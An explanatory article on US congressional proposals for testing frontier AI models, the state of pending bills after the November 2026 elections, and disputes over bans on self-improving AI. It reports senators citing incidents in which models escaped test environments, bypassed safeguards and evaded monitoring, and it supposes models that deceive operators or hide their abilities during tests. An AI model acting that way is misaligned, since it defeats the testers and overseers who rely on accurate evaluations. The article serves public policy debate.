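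The aide suggested dividing the tests by expertise. National security specialists would check whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape test environments. That seems sensible, because the weapons tests require classified knowledge and the others mostly don't. It would also give independent experts a much larger role than the voluntary framework is known to give them.

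Cantwell left the penalties open. The aide said they could be civil or criminal and would "come out during discussions". Until they are set, it is hard to tell how strict the plan would be, since a developer might treat a small fine as a cost of launching early. Her principles also don't cover what happens if there are too few qualified auditors and finished models have to wait.

Cantwell's framework sets out companies' duties to the public more fully than the August letter did, but it offers companies less protection from officials. It includes the published standards and independent experts that the five senators had asked for. It also covers models that escape during tests, a danger the senators had raised without asking a question about it. But none of its six principles covers notice to restricted companies, appeals or limits on export controls. Thune's draft included a right to go to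 court but no clear standard, so a law that met the senators' main demands would have needed parts of both proposals.

### The letter with Mike Rounds

Six days later Cantwell made a more modest request with a Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, and to science adviser Michael Kratsios, asking the administration to speed up federal safety standards and expand independent testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

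They wanted CAISSI, apparently the new name of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to have enough money and technical staff. They also wanted the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models for serious security risks, and qualified private testers to add to that work.

The two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. The last category is so broad that the total is a poor measure of how many incidents were dangerous, but it helps explain why the senators wanted more testers.

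Officials could do much of this under existing law, so the request avoided both the 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto. But a later administration could undo changes made without new legislation, so the request fell short of the "durable" framework in the August letter. Rounds's signature shows that at least one Republican outside Thune's talks wanted the government to test more models, but not that he would make companies submit to the tests.

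### What the November elections could change

On 3 November voters elected a new House and about a third of the Senate, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Republicans therefore kept control of the calendar in both chambers for the rest of 2026. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the old Congress will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Latest known step |
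|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | In the Commerce Committee since September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| Warner's July bill | Sent to the Commerce Committee on 21 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July; Ted Lieu was still promoting it in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; both sponsors were still promoting it in September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Talks stalled by 29 September |
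| Warner's 45-day bill | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
| Cantwell's framework | Published on 7 October without a bill text |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September; not passed |

A Democratic majority in the House could subpoena the voluntary framework, hold the hearings with chief executives that Casar had requested in August, and pass a testing bill, all without Republican support. Solender reported that Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Such a committee could combine work now split among several committees.

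If Democrats held a Senate majority, Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cruz could no longer decide whether testing bills got a hearing there. But he could still object to unanimous consent, as any senator can. Most bills would still need 60 votes, so Democrats would probably have to bargain with Republicans over preemption, much as Klobuchar did.

Trump can also veto a testing bill until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Enacting a testing law before then would require Trump to accept it or many Republicans to defy him.

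A change of majority would therefore help Democrats get the information they want more than it would help them pass the law they want. A House committee would not need approval from the Senate or the president to ask officials for the legal authority behind the June directive or to compel them to testify.

### From testing to bans

The debate intensified again on 24 November, when Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be safely released. The next day, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected four senators' responses. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress must step up.

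Mark Kelly, one of the five who signed the August letter, wanted "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now". Examiners inside a company could see its unreleased models, which would fill the largest gap in the August letter. In August Kelly and his colleagues had written mostly about customers losing access to American models, but by November he was comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

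Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. The bill he and Casar had introduced in September would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use.

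The same article reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, rather than all advanced development. Recursive self-improvement is hard to define because engineers already use AI to write code, including code for training new models. Lawmakers would have to say how much human direction distinguishes a tool from a system that improves itself.

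### What Democrats still disagree about

The Democrats' two main approaches conflict most directly over self-improving AI. Cantwell would give such systems "heightened review and oversight" and require developers to report unsafe cases, while Casar would ban them. Supporters of testing assume that experts can recognise a dangerous system and that its developer can then fix it or hold it back. If a model can hide its abilities or escape during the test, that assumption fails, and a ban looks more reasonable. But enforcing a ban would also require inspectors with much the same access to laboratories that Kelly wants for his examiners.

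Democrats also disagree about how to make companies careful. On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits don't require the government to hire testers or choose a threshold. But they usually come after the harm, and even a large award would be a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

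Democrats disagree about federal preemption of state laws, depending on what they think they can get. Klobuchar was negotiating over a draft that would override some state laws, and Lori Trahan included limited preemption in the FRONTIER Act. The groups that wrote to Thune and Schumer want to keep stricter state laws. Their position is stronger while Congress offers only vague duties, because states would be giving up working rules for uncertain federal ones. A federal audit that a model had to pass would be easier to accept as a replacement, at least for the risks the audit covered.

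They also have not settled which agency should lead. Warner's July bill relied on the NSA, Blumenthal's relies on the Energy Department, and Cantwell wants NIST to write the standards. Thune's draft would have given the main powers to the commerce secretary, who signed the June directive. The NSA knows most about hacking and the national laboratories most about nuclear weapons, so a single tester would be weak in some area. Dividing the work makes sense only if the law also names one official who decides on a restriction and answers for it. Otherwise companies would face the confusion over agencies' roles that the five senators complained about in August.
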